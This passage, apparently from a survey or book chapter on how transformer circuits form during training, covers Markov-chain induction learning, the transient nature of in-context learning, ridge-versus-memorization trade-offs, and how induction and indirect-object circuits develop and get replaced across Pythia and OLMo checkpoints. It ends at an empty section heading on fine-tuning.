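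Chen, Cheng and colleagues cite work by Sabry and Belz (2026) that separates the signatures of induction heads from actual gains in in-context learning. A data change that raises an induction score, which is based on attention patterns, may therefore not improve in-context learning, so that ability should be tested separately.

The computation required limits how widely researchers can apply these methods. Chen, Luo and Pan ran retraining experiments only on models of up to 160 million parameters. For two OLMo models, of 1 and 7 billion parameters, they only scored the training sequences, which took 80 and 384 A100 GPU-hours. The top-ranked sequences for these models looked more abstract, with repeated phrase templates and tables of months and values as well as repeated strings. Because neither model was retrained, the prediction that this text speeds up the formation of induction heads at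 that size remains untested.

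## Can a network use one algorithm first and another later?

Some networks solve part of their task with one algorithm and later replace it with another. An analysis of the finished network recovers only the later one. Researchers have found this in small transformers trained on artificial tasks, where they can write down each candidate algorithm and compare its predictions with the network's.

### From single states to pairs

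In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. They drew each 100-state sequence from a new chain with random probabilities, so the transformers had no single chain to memorize and had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

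Suppose there are two states and the sequence so far is 1 2 1 2 1 1 2 1 2 1. The table compares three ways of predicting the next state.

| Predictor | Probability of state $j$ | Probability of a 2 here |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $1/k$ | 50% |
| Single-state (unigram) | share of $j$ in the sequence | 40% |
| Pair (bigram) | $(c_{ij}+1)/(N_i+k)$ | 71% |

Here $k$ is the number of states, $i$ is the current state, $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$, and $N_i$ is the number of times any state has followed $i$. The single-state predictor gives 1 the higher probability because there are six 1s and four 2s. But the last state is a 1, and four of the five earlier 1s were followed by a 2, so the pair predictor gives 2 a probability of $(4+1)/(5+2)$.

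The transformers went through these predictors in order. Their loss dropped quickly from the uniform level to that of the single-state predictor, stayed near it for a long time, and then dropped again to almost the best possible value. Their output probabilities were closest to the single-state predictor's on the plateau and moved to the pair predictor's during the second drop. After this drop, the attention patterns were those of an induction circuit, except that the second-layer head averaged over all the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Ten runs from different random starting points passed through the same stages at slightly different times. When each state depended on the previous two, a larger transformer went through a fourth stage, in which it counted triples.

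This order doesn't show whether counting single states helps a network learn to count pairs. To find out, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains in which both states are equally common in the long run, so single-state counts are useless. These networks learned to predict the original chains much faster and without a long plateau. Learning to count single states therefore seems to delay learning to count pairs.

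Removing the single-state signal also strengthens the pair signal, which could explain some of the faster learning. In a two-state chain without the single-state signal, the probability that the next state is 1 differs by one half on average depending on the current state, compared with one third in the original data.

A simplified model explains how the delay could arise. Its first layer has one weight for each distance it can look back, and its second layer has a table of weights for matching states. To count pairs, the first layer must look back one place and the second must match identical states. If the first layer looks only at the current position and the second treats all states alike, the model counts single states instead.

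In the first step of gradient descent, the second layer already moves in the right direction, because weights that match identical states grow about four times as much as the others. But the first layer's gradient mostly favours the current position. It starts to favour the previous position only in the next step, once the second layer has begun to match identical states. This agrees with Muşat and colleagues' result that matching forms before previous-token attention. On chains without a single-state signal, the first layer's gradient no longer strongly favours the current position. The simplified model spends little or no time at the single-state solution, so it does not fully explain the long plateau in transformers.

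The calculation also predicts that, as a side effect of learning to look back one place, the first layer temporarily gives extra weight to looking back three, five or any other odd number of places. Edelman and colleagues found the same pattern in their transformers shortly before the second drop. A researcher who examined only a checkpoint from that period might look for the pattern's function, although it has none in the task.

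If the training sequences come from a fixed set of chains, a network can also memorize the chains and identify which one produced a given sequence. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares networks with four predictors, since both memorizing and generalizing can use either single states or pairs. The training loss again has plateaus near the losses of some of these predictors. With few chains, the network's output is consistent with identifying the chain from single states at first and then gradually shifting to pairs.

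### In-context learning that fades

In the Markov task, the later predictor improves on the earlier one. A network can also abandon an algorithm that works on new inputs for one that works only on familiar ones. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on sequences of eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth picture to label. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth, so a network could copy the label from the sequence. Each character also kept its label throughout training, so the network could instead use a label stored in its weights (in-weights learning).

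Both strategies give the right answer on training sequences, so training accuracy doesn't show which one the network is using. To measure in-context learning, the researchers randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the characters in each test sequence, which made memorized labels useless. To measure in-weights learning, they used sequences with no earlier example of the character to be labelled.

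In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier work with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 training steps, before the peak, so it did not show the decline. Most of the new runs lasted up to 50 million steps. Deeper networks did not retain the ability more reliably. The ability took longer to fade when there were more characters to learn or when character frequencies were moderately uneven.

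The clearest remedy was a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which kept in-context learning from fading for as long as the researchers trained. A stronger penalty brought the fading back. The small penalty's effect suggests that the in-context solution needs smaller weights overall, much as the generalizing solution does in modular addition. The researchers describe the fading as the opposite of grokking because the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one.

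Singh and colleagues suspected that in-context learning and in-weights learning compete for space in the residual stream. In-context learning did fade more slowly in networks with a wider residual stream. But the extra width might instead have made in-context learning easier, so they also trained networks on data that allowed only one of the strategies. In those networks, width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning, so reduced competition is the more likely explanation.

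None of these experiments used a language model, although in-context learning also faded when the researchers replaced the pictures with a language model's token embeddings. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports fading in a different classification task, after adding an MLP gave the transformer a way to memorize. When in-context learning was near its peak, the network's weights resembled those of a hand-built in-context solution, which suggests a recognizable algorithm was present before the fading.

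### Two strategies that share a layer

Competition could explain why in-context learning fades, but not why it appears at all if the network ends up using a different strategy. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a transformer small enough to analyse in detail, with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Each sequence contained two labelled pictures of characters and a third to label, drawn from a set of 12,800 characters.

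This network ended up with a hybrid strategy rather than pure in-weights learning. It recalls which label belongs to the picture but can give that label only by copying it from the sequence. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning. The network found the correct label when it was in the sequence, even next to the wrong picture, but barely beat guessing when the label was missing.

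Suppose character X had label 24 during training and Y had label 25. In each test sequence below, the network has to predict the label of X.

| Sequence shows | In-context answer | Hybrid answer |
|---|---|---|
| X with 24, Y with 25 (as in training) | 24 | 24 |
| X with 0, Y with 1 | 0 | a guess |
| Z with 24, Y with 25 | a guess | 24 |
| X with 25, Y with 24 | 25 | 24 |

The last row shows which strategy dominates, because the two strategies give opposite answers there. In-context learning dominated early. The strategies coexisted between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and the hybrid dominated after that.

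For in-context learning, the network used an ordinary induction circuit. Under the hybrid strategy, the second-layer heads still found and copied a label, but the first-layer heads attended to the current token instead of the previous one. Singh and colleagues think these first-layer heads convert each label into a typical representation of its character, which the second layer can match to the picture, but they could not verify this directly.

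They tested where the change took place by combining weights from different checkpoints. When they gave earlier checkpoints the final second layer, every checkpoint after the initial plateau behaved almost as it had with its own second layer, including those from the in-context stage. When they kept the first layer from one checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones, the behaviour stopped changing. The switch between strategies therefore depended on the first layer, and both strategies used nearly the same second layer.

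A further experiment suggests that the shared layer also helped in-context learning to form. The researchers trained new networks on sequences that assigned labels to characters at random, so that only in-context learning could work. Networks trained from scratch stalled on a long plateau, but networks learned quickly when given the frozen second layer and output weights of a network that had finished standard training. This result was ambiguous because the donor network had used in-context learning earlier in its training, and its second layer might have kept some trace of it.

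To rule this out, they took second layers from a network trained on data that allowed only the hybrid strategy. Second layers saved after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences enabled in-context learning, but earlier and later ones did not. A partly developed hybrid circuit can therefore supply what in-context learning needs, even if the network has never learned in context. They also continued training this network on the standard data. In-context learning appeared briefly when they started from early checkpoints, but not at all when they started after the hybrid strategy had fully formed. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

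Their toy model represents each strategy as a product of three parts, two of them shared:

$$L = \big(\lVert a^*b^*c^*-abc\rVert^2+\mu\big)\,\lVert d^*b^*c^*-dbc\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert ad\rVert^2$$

Each letter is a vector, the stars mark target values, and the products are tensor products, which contain every combination of entries. In the first layer, $a$ is the part for in-context learning and $d$ is the part for the hybrid. Both use the same second layer, $b$ and $c$. The last term penalizes having both $a$ and $d$. Because $d$ has 160 entries and $a$ only 20, the in-context circuit forms first. But with $\mu=0.1$, even a perfect in-context circuit leaves a loss equal to a tenth of the hybrid's remaining error. Learning $d$ can reduce the loss to zero, so $d$ keeps growing until the penalty drives $a$ toward zero.

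If $\mu$ is zero, the two strategies can reach the same loss, and the faster one stays. The researchers applied this to the real task, where in-context learning is at a disadvantage because it has to match two different drawings of the same character. When they made the matching picture identical to the one being asked about, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network, though even without this change it had only partly faded there by the end of the run. The success of this intervention, which the toy model suggested, is better evidence for the model than its resemblance to the loss curves, because the researchers chose the model's terms to reproduce cooperation and competition.

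### From ridge regression to known tasks

In-context linear regression allows a more exact comparison, because the best predictions with and without memorization both have formulas. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) gave each network sequences of 16 pairs $(x, y)$. In every sequence, $y$ equals $t^\top x$ plus noise, where $t$ is a hidden list of eight coefficients called the task. Each sequence's task came from a fixed set of $M$ tasks, which the researchers had drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

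A network can estimate $t$ without knowing the set by *ridge regression*, which fits the pairs while pulling the coefficients slightly towards zero:

$$\hat t_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

where $X$ and $Y$ contain the pairs seen so far, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $I$ is the identity matrix. The specialized predictor, called dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error), averages the known tasks instead, giving most weight to those that fit the pairs best:

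$$\hat t_{\text{dMMSE}} = \frac{\sum_m w_m t_m}{\sum_m w_m}, \qquad w_m = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-t_m^\top x_j)^2\Big)$$

For example, a training set might have only two tasks, with single coefficients of 0.5 and 2, and the study's noise variance of 0.125. After the pair $x=1$, $y=1$, ridge regression estimates the coefficient as 0.89 and dMMSE as 0.57. If the same pair occurs again, the estimates are 0.94 and 0.50. The ridge estimate approaches the new coefficient, 1, while the dMMSE estimate approaches the nearest training task, 0.5. dMMSE is the better predictor when the true coefficient is one of the training tasks, as it always is during training.

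The final predictor depended on the number of tasks. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to dMMSE, those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between. With very few tasks, training led straight to dMMSE. With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the network specialized. Carroll and colleagues credit Panwar and colleagues with first observing this fall and rise in 2024. They add that the networks' predictions on familiar tasks also moved towards ridge regression and then away from it.

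### Simplicity early, accuracy late

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a changing balance between loss and complexity. In singular learning theory, the statistical theory behind developmental interpretability, the probability of the weights around a solution $u$ after $n$ examples depends on its free energy,

$$F_n(u) \approx n\,\ell(u)+\lambda(u)\log n$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of effective complexity. A lower free energy means a higher probability. The loss is multiplied by $n$ and the complexity only by its logarithm, so a simple but inaccurate solution can have the advantage at first and lose it later. If the specialized solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a coefficient higher by 20, it becomes the more probable one after about 19,800 examples. With half the loss difference, this takes about 42,600.

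More training tasks make dMMSE harder to represent and reduce its advantage in loss, and both changes delay the switch. The researchers confirmed that the loss difference shrinks. The estimated complexity of networks that ended near dMMSE also rose with the number of tasks, and it passed that of ridge networks at about the point where the detour begins. But it unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 tasks, which may mean that those networks only approximated dMMSE.

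The theory implies that every network should eventually stop using ridge regression, but networks trained on many tasks were still using it when training ended. The researchers leave open whether this is due to limited capacity, too little training, or a real difference between gradient descent and the theory.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar trade-off into numerical predictions. Their method comes from rational analysis, an approach in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to the data under given limits. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of a memorizing and a generalizing predictor, with the weights set by

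$$\log\frac{P(\text{mem})}{P(\text{gen})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is. $K$ is the size of each predictor's code and data after compression with standard programs. The exponent $\alpha$ makes evidence accumulate more slowly as training goes on.

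The researchers fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and used one set of values for 11 training runs. They tested the formula on linear regression, on a classification task, and on estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a sequence of draws. It predicted the networks' outputs closely, including at combinations of training time and number of tasks not used for fitting. In linear regression it explained 97% of the variance on average.

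Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the time at which memorization takes over:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty or halving the loss difference would make the wait four times longer. In the urn task, the switch came disproportionately later as the number of urns increased, although the last two measured points departed from the prediction. Wurgaft and colleagues also observed a slow drift towards memorization when the number of tasks was high. The apparent threshold above which networks keep generalizing may therefore depend partly on how long researchers train them.

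The close fit supports the trade-off as a description of behaviour, but it does not show that the network contains two separate circuits and shifts weight between them. A single computation that changes gradually could produce outputs that look like a weighted average of two predictors. The measure of complexity is also indirect, because a predictor that compresses well may still be hard for a transformer to implement, and the fitted exponent $\beta$ accounts for some of that difference.

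Turnbull and Simon (2026) offer such a single-computation account in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. They studied linear regression in kernel machines, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs and so cannot form circuits. As the number of training examples grows, these machines fit polynomials of increasing degree. At degree three they come close to ridge regression, and higher-degree terms then shift the predictions towards the training tasks. On this view, the generalizing solution is approximately an unfinished version of the memorizing one, and the machine never replaces one algorithm with another.

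The theory matches experiments with up to 50,000 training examples, but its predictions for larger numbers come only from the formulas. In a test on transformers prompted by the theory, Turnbull and Simon removed higher-order statistical patterns from the training tasks but kept the number of tasks the same, and memorization came much later. Transformers may therefore depend on the same patterns, but the test does not rule out distinct circuits. In the picture-labelling network, exchanging weights showed that the switch happened in one layer, which the outputs alone would not reveal.

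### Precursor, rival or scaffold

An early mechanism is a precursor to a later one if the later one keeps some of its parts, a rival if it slows the later one's formation, and a scaffold if the later one needs it to form. A mechanism can be both a precursor and a rival, because "precursor" describes the weights, while "rival" and "scaffold" describe the effect on learning.

| Relation | Experiment | Expected result |
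|---|---|---|
| Precursor | Put parts of the finished network into earlier checkpoints | The earlier mechanism still works |
| Rival | Prevent the early mechanism from forming | The later one forms sooner |
| Scaffold | Prevent the early mechanism from forming | The later one forms late or never |

The order of appearance is the same in all three cases, so checkpoints alone can't tell the cases apart. By these tests, counting single states looks like a rival of counting pairs, though the doubt about the altered data remains. The slow phase in Reddy's experiments looks more like a scaffold, since most runs without it never found the induction solution.

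In-context learning in the picture-labelling network was a precursor of the hybrid strategy, because the second layer from the end of training still supported in-context learning when used in earlier checkpoints. The hybrid strategy helped in-context learning form and later replaced it, so a mechanism can help another form before dominating the output. It is less clear whether in-context learning then slowed the hybrid. The hybrid's loss briefly rose as in-context learning formed, in both the toy model and the real network, which suggests that the two compete. A direct test would block previous-token attention throughout standard training and record when the hybrid strategy takes over.

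These relations affect the date researchers get when they trace an algorithm's parts back through earlier checkpoints. The second-layer heads of the finished picture-labelling network were already working near the start of training, when they still belonged mainly to an induction circuit. Dating the hybrid strategy from those heads would place it millions of sequences too early. To date the strategy itself, researchers need inputs on which it and its predecessor give different answers, such as the swapped labels, and they can design those inputs only if they already suspect what the predecessor was.

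## When do known circuits form in language models, and do they last?

Retraining a large language model to study one circuit is usually too expensive, but some developers have published checkpoints from complete training runs. Researchers who know a circuit from the finished model can search these checkpoints to see when its parts appeared and whether the same parts still performed its function hundreds of billions of tokens later.

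Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked four simple tasks in the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models were all trained on the same dataset for about 300 billion tokens, and each has 154 public checkpoints.

### The indirect-object task and its circuit

Indirect object identification is the best understood of the four tasks. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The model's score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In an altered prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John".

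Kevin Wang and colleagues had worked out how GPT-2 small solves this task. Tigges and colleagues repeated the analysis on the last checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and found a similar three-step procedure. First, induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. In larger models, duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its earlier occurrence, also do this. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) then use this information to direct the next heads away from "John". Finally, name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy suppression heads lower the logit of the repeated name. In GPT-2, copy suppression heads hurt performance because they lower the correct name's logit, but in Pythia they help.

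The other tasks are choosing a pronoun that fits a name, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and completing a span of years with a later year.

### Searching for the circuit at each checkpoint

A circuit in this study is a set of edges, each of which carries the output of one attention head or MLP to the input of another. Ablating every edge in turn at every checkpoint, with activations from the altered prompt, would take too long, so Tigges and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients:

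$$\text{effect of an edge} \approx (a'-a)^\top \nabla L$$

Here $a$ is the activation on the normal prompt, $a'$ is the activation on the altered one, and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, which makes the estimate more reliable. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring edges, up to 5% of the model's edges, that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other edges carried activations from the altered prompt.

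This procedure needs a model that can already do the task. At early checkpoints the model has hardly any performance to preserve, and Tigges and colleagues warn that the circuits they found there are generally not meaningful.

### Similar token counts at different sizes

Models of different sizes learned each task after about the same number of tokens. Beyond a certain size, more parameters did not speed up learning and sometimes slowed it. On the indirect-object task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model.

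The relevant heads also appeared at similar points:

| Type of head | What it does | Tokens seen when it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Continues a pattern from earlier in the text | Soon after 2 billion |
| Successor | Favours the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | About the same time |
| Name-mover | Copies the correct name to the output | 2 to 8 billion |
| Copy suppression | Lowers the logit of a name that is already likely | Similar range, at varying speeds |

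Tigges and colleagues conclude that these heads are probably responsible for the new abilities, since the heads appeared with the abilities or just before them. However, the researchers counted only heads inside the circuit for the task, and a circuit is meaningful only once the model can do the task. Their method would therefore tend to miss a name-mover head that formed long before the ability, so the close timing is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it seems.

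They suggest that models of all sizes learn common skills at similar times because the same data exposes them to those skills equally often. But the Pythia models also share a context length and a batch size of 2.1 million tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues' formula uses only these two quantities to predict when induction heads form. Comparing models within one suite therefore cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the batch size. It also gives little reason to expect the skills to emerge at the same token counts in a model with a different training setup.

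### Replacement of heads

The circuits' heads continued to change after the circuits had formed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. The main successor head lost its function near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 became more active in the same role. Performance on the tasks stayed level. Earlier studies of small models did not find such changes, possibly because their training runs lasted 50 million tokens or fewer.

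Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They used path patching, in which a researcher alters the output of one head, lets the change reach only chosen later heads, and measures the effect on the answer. For each of the three steps, they calculated

$$\text{share of a step} = \frac{\text{total effect of heads with the expected role}}{\text{total effect of all heads that could influence this step}}$$

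They reclassified heads at each checkpoint by testing what each head did. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The shares stayed fairly constant in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and did not shift when individual heads gained or lost a role.

This is good evidence that the three roles outlast the heads that fill them. It does not show that the model used this algorithm from the start, because the measurements begin only when all the types of head are present and would miss any earlier phase in which the model solved the task another way. With a share of 50%, heads that fit none of the roles could also have changed. The description is coarse enough that the 160-million-parameter model counts as running the same algorithm as the larger ones, even though it has no duplicate-token heads.

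Tigges and colleagues also compared the circuits component by component. Each circuit generally became more similar to its final form during training, though with many fluctuations, and circuits were more stable in larger models. The pronoun circuit still changed considerably late in training. Some of these changes may come from the circuit search, because when two heads are nearly interchangeable, a slight change in their scores can change which one is included in the smallest sufficient circuit. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with more heads in the same role.

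### How selective does an induction head have to be?

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Yongzhong Xu measured this replacement for induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its MLPs and uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters. Xu describes ten checkpoints per model, but the paper's list of limitations gives eight for OLMoE.

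To find induction heads, Xu used sequences of 256 random tokens in which a pair A B occurs once and A then appears again. The *selectivity* of a head is its attention from the second A to B, divided by its average attention to other positions. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity was at least 50. For example, with 200 other positions, a head reaches 50 when it puts 20% of its attention on B and 0.4% on each of the others.

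| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of training, in tokens | 300 billion | 3.0 trillion | 5.1 trillion |
| First checkpoint with at least three induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| Induction heads at the end | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| First checkpoint with all of the final heads | 80 billion | 3.0 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
| Overlap of first and final circuits | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

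In every model, the circuit had nearly its final number of heads by about 20 billion tokens. But Xu found that the first heads to pass the threshold overlapped with the final ones by only about a third, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. For example, if five heads pass at first and four pass at the end, with two in common, the overlap is 2/7, or 0.29.

The same overlap can result from different changes. In OLMo 1B, the overlap is low because the circuit gained heads; it lost none of its first set. In the other two models, early heads lost the induction pattern while new ones gained it. The sets are also so small that replacing one head out of three lowers the overlap to 0.5.

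The threshold affects both the date and the overlap. The last head to join in OLMo 1B reached a selectivity of only 56, so a slightly stricter threshold would exclude it and could make the circuit look complete much earlier. In Pythia 1B, one of the two strongest early heads fell from 164 to about 50, so whether it left the circuit depends on the exact threshold. A much looser test counts the heads whose selectivity exceeds chance, which Xu estimated by measuring attention to randomly chosen positions. In Pythia 1B, 20 heads exceeded the 99th percentile of this control at step 1,000 and 33 at the end, compared with the three that pass the threshold of 50.

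Still, the evidence for replacement holds for thresholds from 30 to 100, where the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5. In OLMoE, the scores of the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, well below the lowest of these thresholds.

The dates are less certain. Xu's main series for Pythia 1B has no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, so the heads seen at 6 billion could have formed earlier in that gap. In the separate test of chance levels, the most selective head had already reached 125 at step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, which agrees with Tigges and colleagues. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, and the heads may have formed long before it.

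### What became of the faded heads

A head can lose the induction pattern and still contribute to induction, so Xu set groups of heads to zero and measured how often the model predicted B. In Pythia 1B, removing the three heads that later faded lowered this rate by about 10 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but did not lower it at the end of training. By then, these heads had become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text.

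In OLMoE, removing all the faded heads together at the end of training still lowered performance by 4 points. The two strongest early heads had become duplicate-token heads. One of them no longer showed any induction pattern, yet removing it alone lowered performance by 3.1 points. Removing another head, which had been a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and never an induction head, lowered performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. Finding the earlier occurrence of A is a useful step towards finding B, so *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* treats the heads that changed as having moved to another role in the same circuit. On this view, counting only heads with the induction pattern overstates how much of the working circuit disappeared.

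Only some kinds of head showed turnover. Heads that became attention sinks remained sinks, and their number only grew, from 7 to 63 in Pythia 1B and from 11 to 202 in OLMo 1B. In the two OLMo-family models, sinks became common 10 to 20 times later in training than induction heads.

These results mostly agree with those of Tigges and colleagues, since in both studies the roles last longer than the individual heads that perform them. Xu also concludes that the induction ability is stable, but the ablation test doesn't support this. Removing some heads at formation lowered accuracy by 10 points, so accuracy must have been at least 10% then, and by the end it was only 4% to 5%. The test used random tokens, which may be a poor measure of what a well-trained model does with real text. Tigges and colleagues' tasks are better evidence of a stable ability, because performance on them rarely declined.

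### Function and weight structure in 22 checkpoints

A more closely spaced series shows the formation period in greater detail. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, examined 22 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and 410M and compared what heads do with the structure of their weights. An attention head scores a pair of positions $i$ and $j$ by

$$\text{score}(i,j) = x_i^\top M x_j, \qquad M = W_q^\top W_k$$

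where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions and $W_q$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. The Pythia models also mark position by rotating part of each query and key through angles that grow with position. At each frequency $\theta_t$ of this rotation, the interaction between query and key can be written as a complex matrix $M_t$. For a given vector $n$, the difference between looking a distance $\Delta$ one way and the same distance the other way is

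$$\text{score}(\Delta)-\text{score}(-\Delta) = \sum_t 2\sin(\Delta\theta_t)\; n^\top \operatorname{Im}(M_t)\, n$$

so the imaginary part of $M_t$ carries the sense of direction. Li measured how much of a head's rotary weight is imaginary. In a random matrix the share is 0.5.

For about the first half-billion training tokens, all heads looked random. Between steps 512 and 1,000, or 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, attention to the preceding token rose from 0.37 to 0.95 in the head that became the previous-token head, in both models. Induction followed, between 1 and 4 billion tokens. Muşat and colleagues derived the opposite order for simplified networks. The difference may be because previous-token attention is useful in real text even without an induction circuit.

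The weights changed in two ways, at different times. Compared with other heads in its model, the previous-token head went from the bottom 4% for directional share to roughly the top tenth between the same two checkpoints at which its attention changed. But its directional share itself grew slowly, from 0.500 to 0.578 by the end of training. Most other heads meanwhile lost the rotational structure of a random matrix. Li measured this with

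$$D = \frac{\sum_r |\operatorname{Im}\lambda_r|}{\sum_r |\lambda_r|}$$

where $\lambda_r$ are the eigenvalues of $M$. The median of $D$ across heads was 0.61 at the start and fell to about 0.40 in one model and 0.45 in the other, mostly after 4 billion tokens. The contrast between previous-token heads and the rest in the finished model is therefore largely a product of training that came after the head already worked.

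Li recorded the questions in advance and hoped the weight measure would identify which head would become the previous-token head before the circuit formed, but reports that it could not do so reliably. Li also warns that the checkpoints cannot show whether structure or function came first in the period from 1 to 4 billion tokens, because both changed between neighbouring checkpoints.

To test whether the circuit needs this structure to form, Li trained two-layer networks on a task that requires induction and penalized particular kinds of weight structure. None of the constraints prevented the circuit from forming. When the directional part was suppressed, the circuit took about 1.4 times as long to form, but the network still learned the task with a different attention mechanism. In networks with learned position vectors, forcing $M$ to be symmetric delayed the circuit from 600 steps to 1,740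 on average.

In contrast, removing the directional part from a single head of the finished Pythia 410M raised its loss on repeated sequences from 0.52 to 2.24. A trained circuit can thus depend heavily on a structure that training did not require. The two results come from networks of very different sizes, so they do not show that Pythia would have learned a different solution without that structure.

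### Copying, withholding and retrieval

Other circuits form over much longer periods. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how models label sentences with arbitrary words. In a typical prompt, two sentences about food have the label "foo", two favourable reviews have the label "bar", and the model has to label another sentence about food from these examples alone.

Gao and Gao worked out the circuit mainly in Qwen3-4B, a finished model with 4 billion parameters. Some heads store the topic or sentiment of each sentence at the position of its label. Later heads, called *reader heads*, match the new sentence to these records and copy the label that fits. Another signal records whether any label has occurred more than once. If none has, the reader heads mostly attend to the start of the prompt, and the model usually gives no label.

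They then looked for three corresponding behaviours in checkpoints of OLMo-2, a different model family. Half of the prompts used two labels twice each, and the other half used four labels once each.

| Behaviour | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a repeated label | From the first checkpoint (21 billion tokens) | From the first checkpoint (42 billion) |
| Withholds a label if none repeats | Begins between 315 and 839 billion | Already at the first checkpoint |
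| Retrieves the right label by class, even if none repeats | Not by 4 trillion | By 630 billion |

Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit forms in a fixed order, but neither model shows the whole order. The smaller model learns to copy before it learns to withhold, and it never learns to retrieve. The larger model can already copy and withhold at its first checkpoint, so it shows only that retrieval develops after both.

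Gao and Gao argue that the parts depend on one another in this order. It makes sense that copying comes before withholding, because there has to be something to withhold. That doesn't explain why withholding should come before retrieval, and one of their experiments suggests that it need not. They trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task, and the models learned to retrieve labels without developing the signal for withholding. The signal appeared only when they changed the training data so that retrieving a label was wrong if no label repeated.

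The evidence for retrieval in OLMo-2 7B is also thin. Each measurement used only 30 prompts of each kind, and accuracy at 630 billion tokens was 0.67, or about 20 correct answers. A model choosing between two labels at random would do that well about one time in 20. The preference for the right label was similar at the last checkpoint, which makes a fluke less likely. But Gao and Gao inferred this stage from the model's answers and did not follow the reader heads through training.

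Their ablations suggest that the effect of some parts changed during training. In the early 7B model, removing duplicate-token heads made it give more labels when none repeated. In the finished 7B model, removing them had the opposite effect, as in Qwen.

### Few runs and wide gaps

Tigges and colleagues, Li, and *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* all find that induction forms in Pythia at about 2 billion tokens, but they all used the same public Pythia runs, with the same data and batch size. Their different methods support one another, but the studies do not test whether induction would form at the same point if the models were trained again. Xu has one run per model and expects different heads to fade in another run.

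The spacing of checkpoints limits how well one can tell whether a change was sudden. Attention sinks in OLMo 1B rose from 7% to 70% of heads between neighbouring checkpoints, but those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half the length of Pythia's training. The rise could have been abrupt or steady within that interval.

The tasks are also simple enough for small models to learn, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more varied solutions, may not show the same stability. They measured performance in models of up to 12 billion parameters but searched for circuits only in models of up to 2.8 billion. Two of the studies are preprints by single authors, so their more specific claims, such as what happened to OLMoE's faded heads, need confirmation by other researchers on other runs.

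### Circuits under fine-tuning

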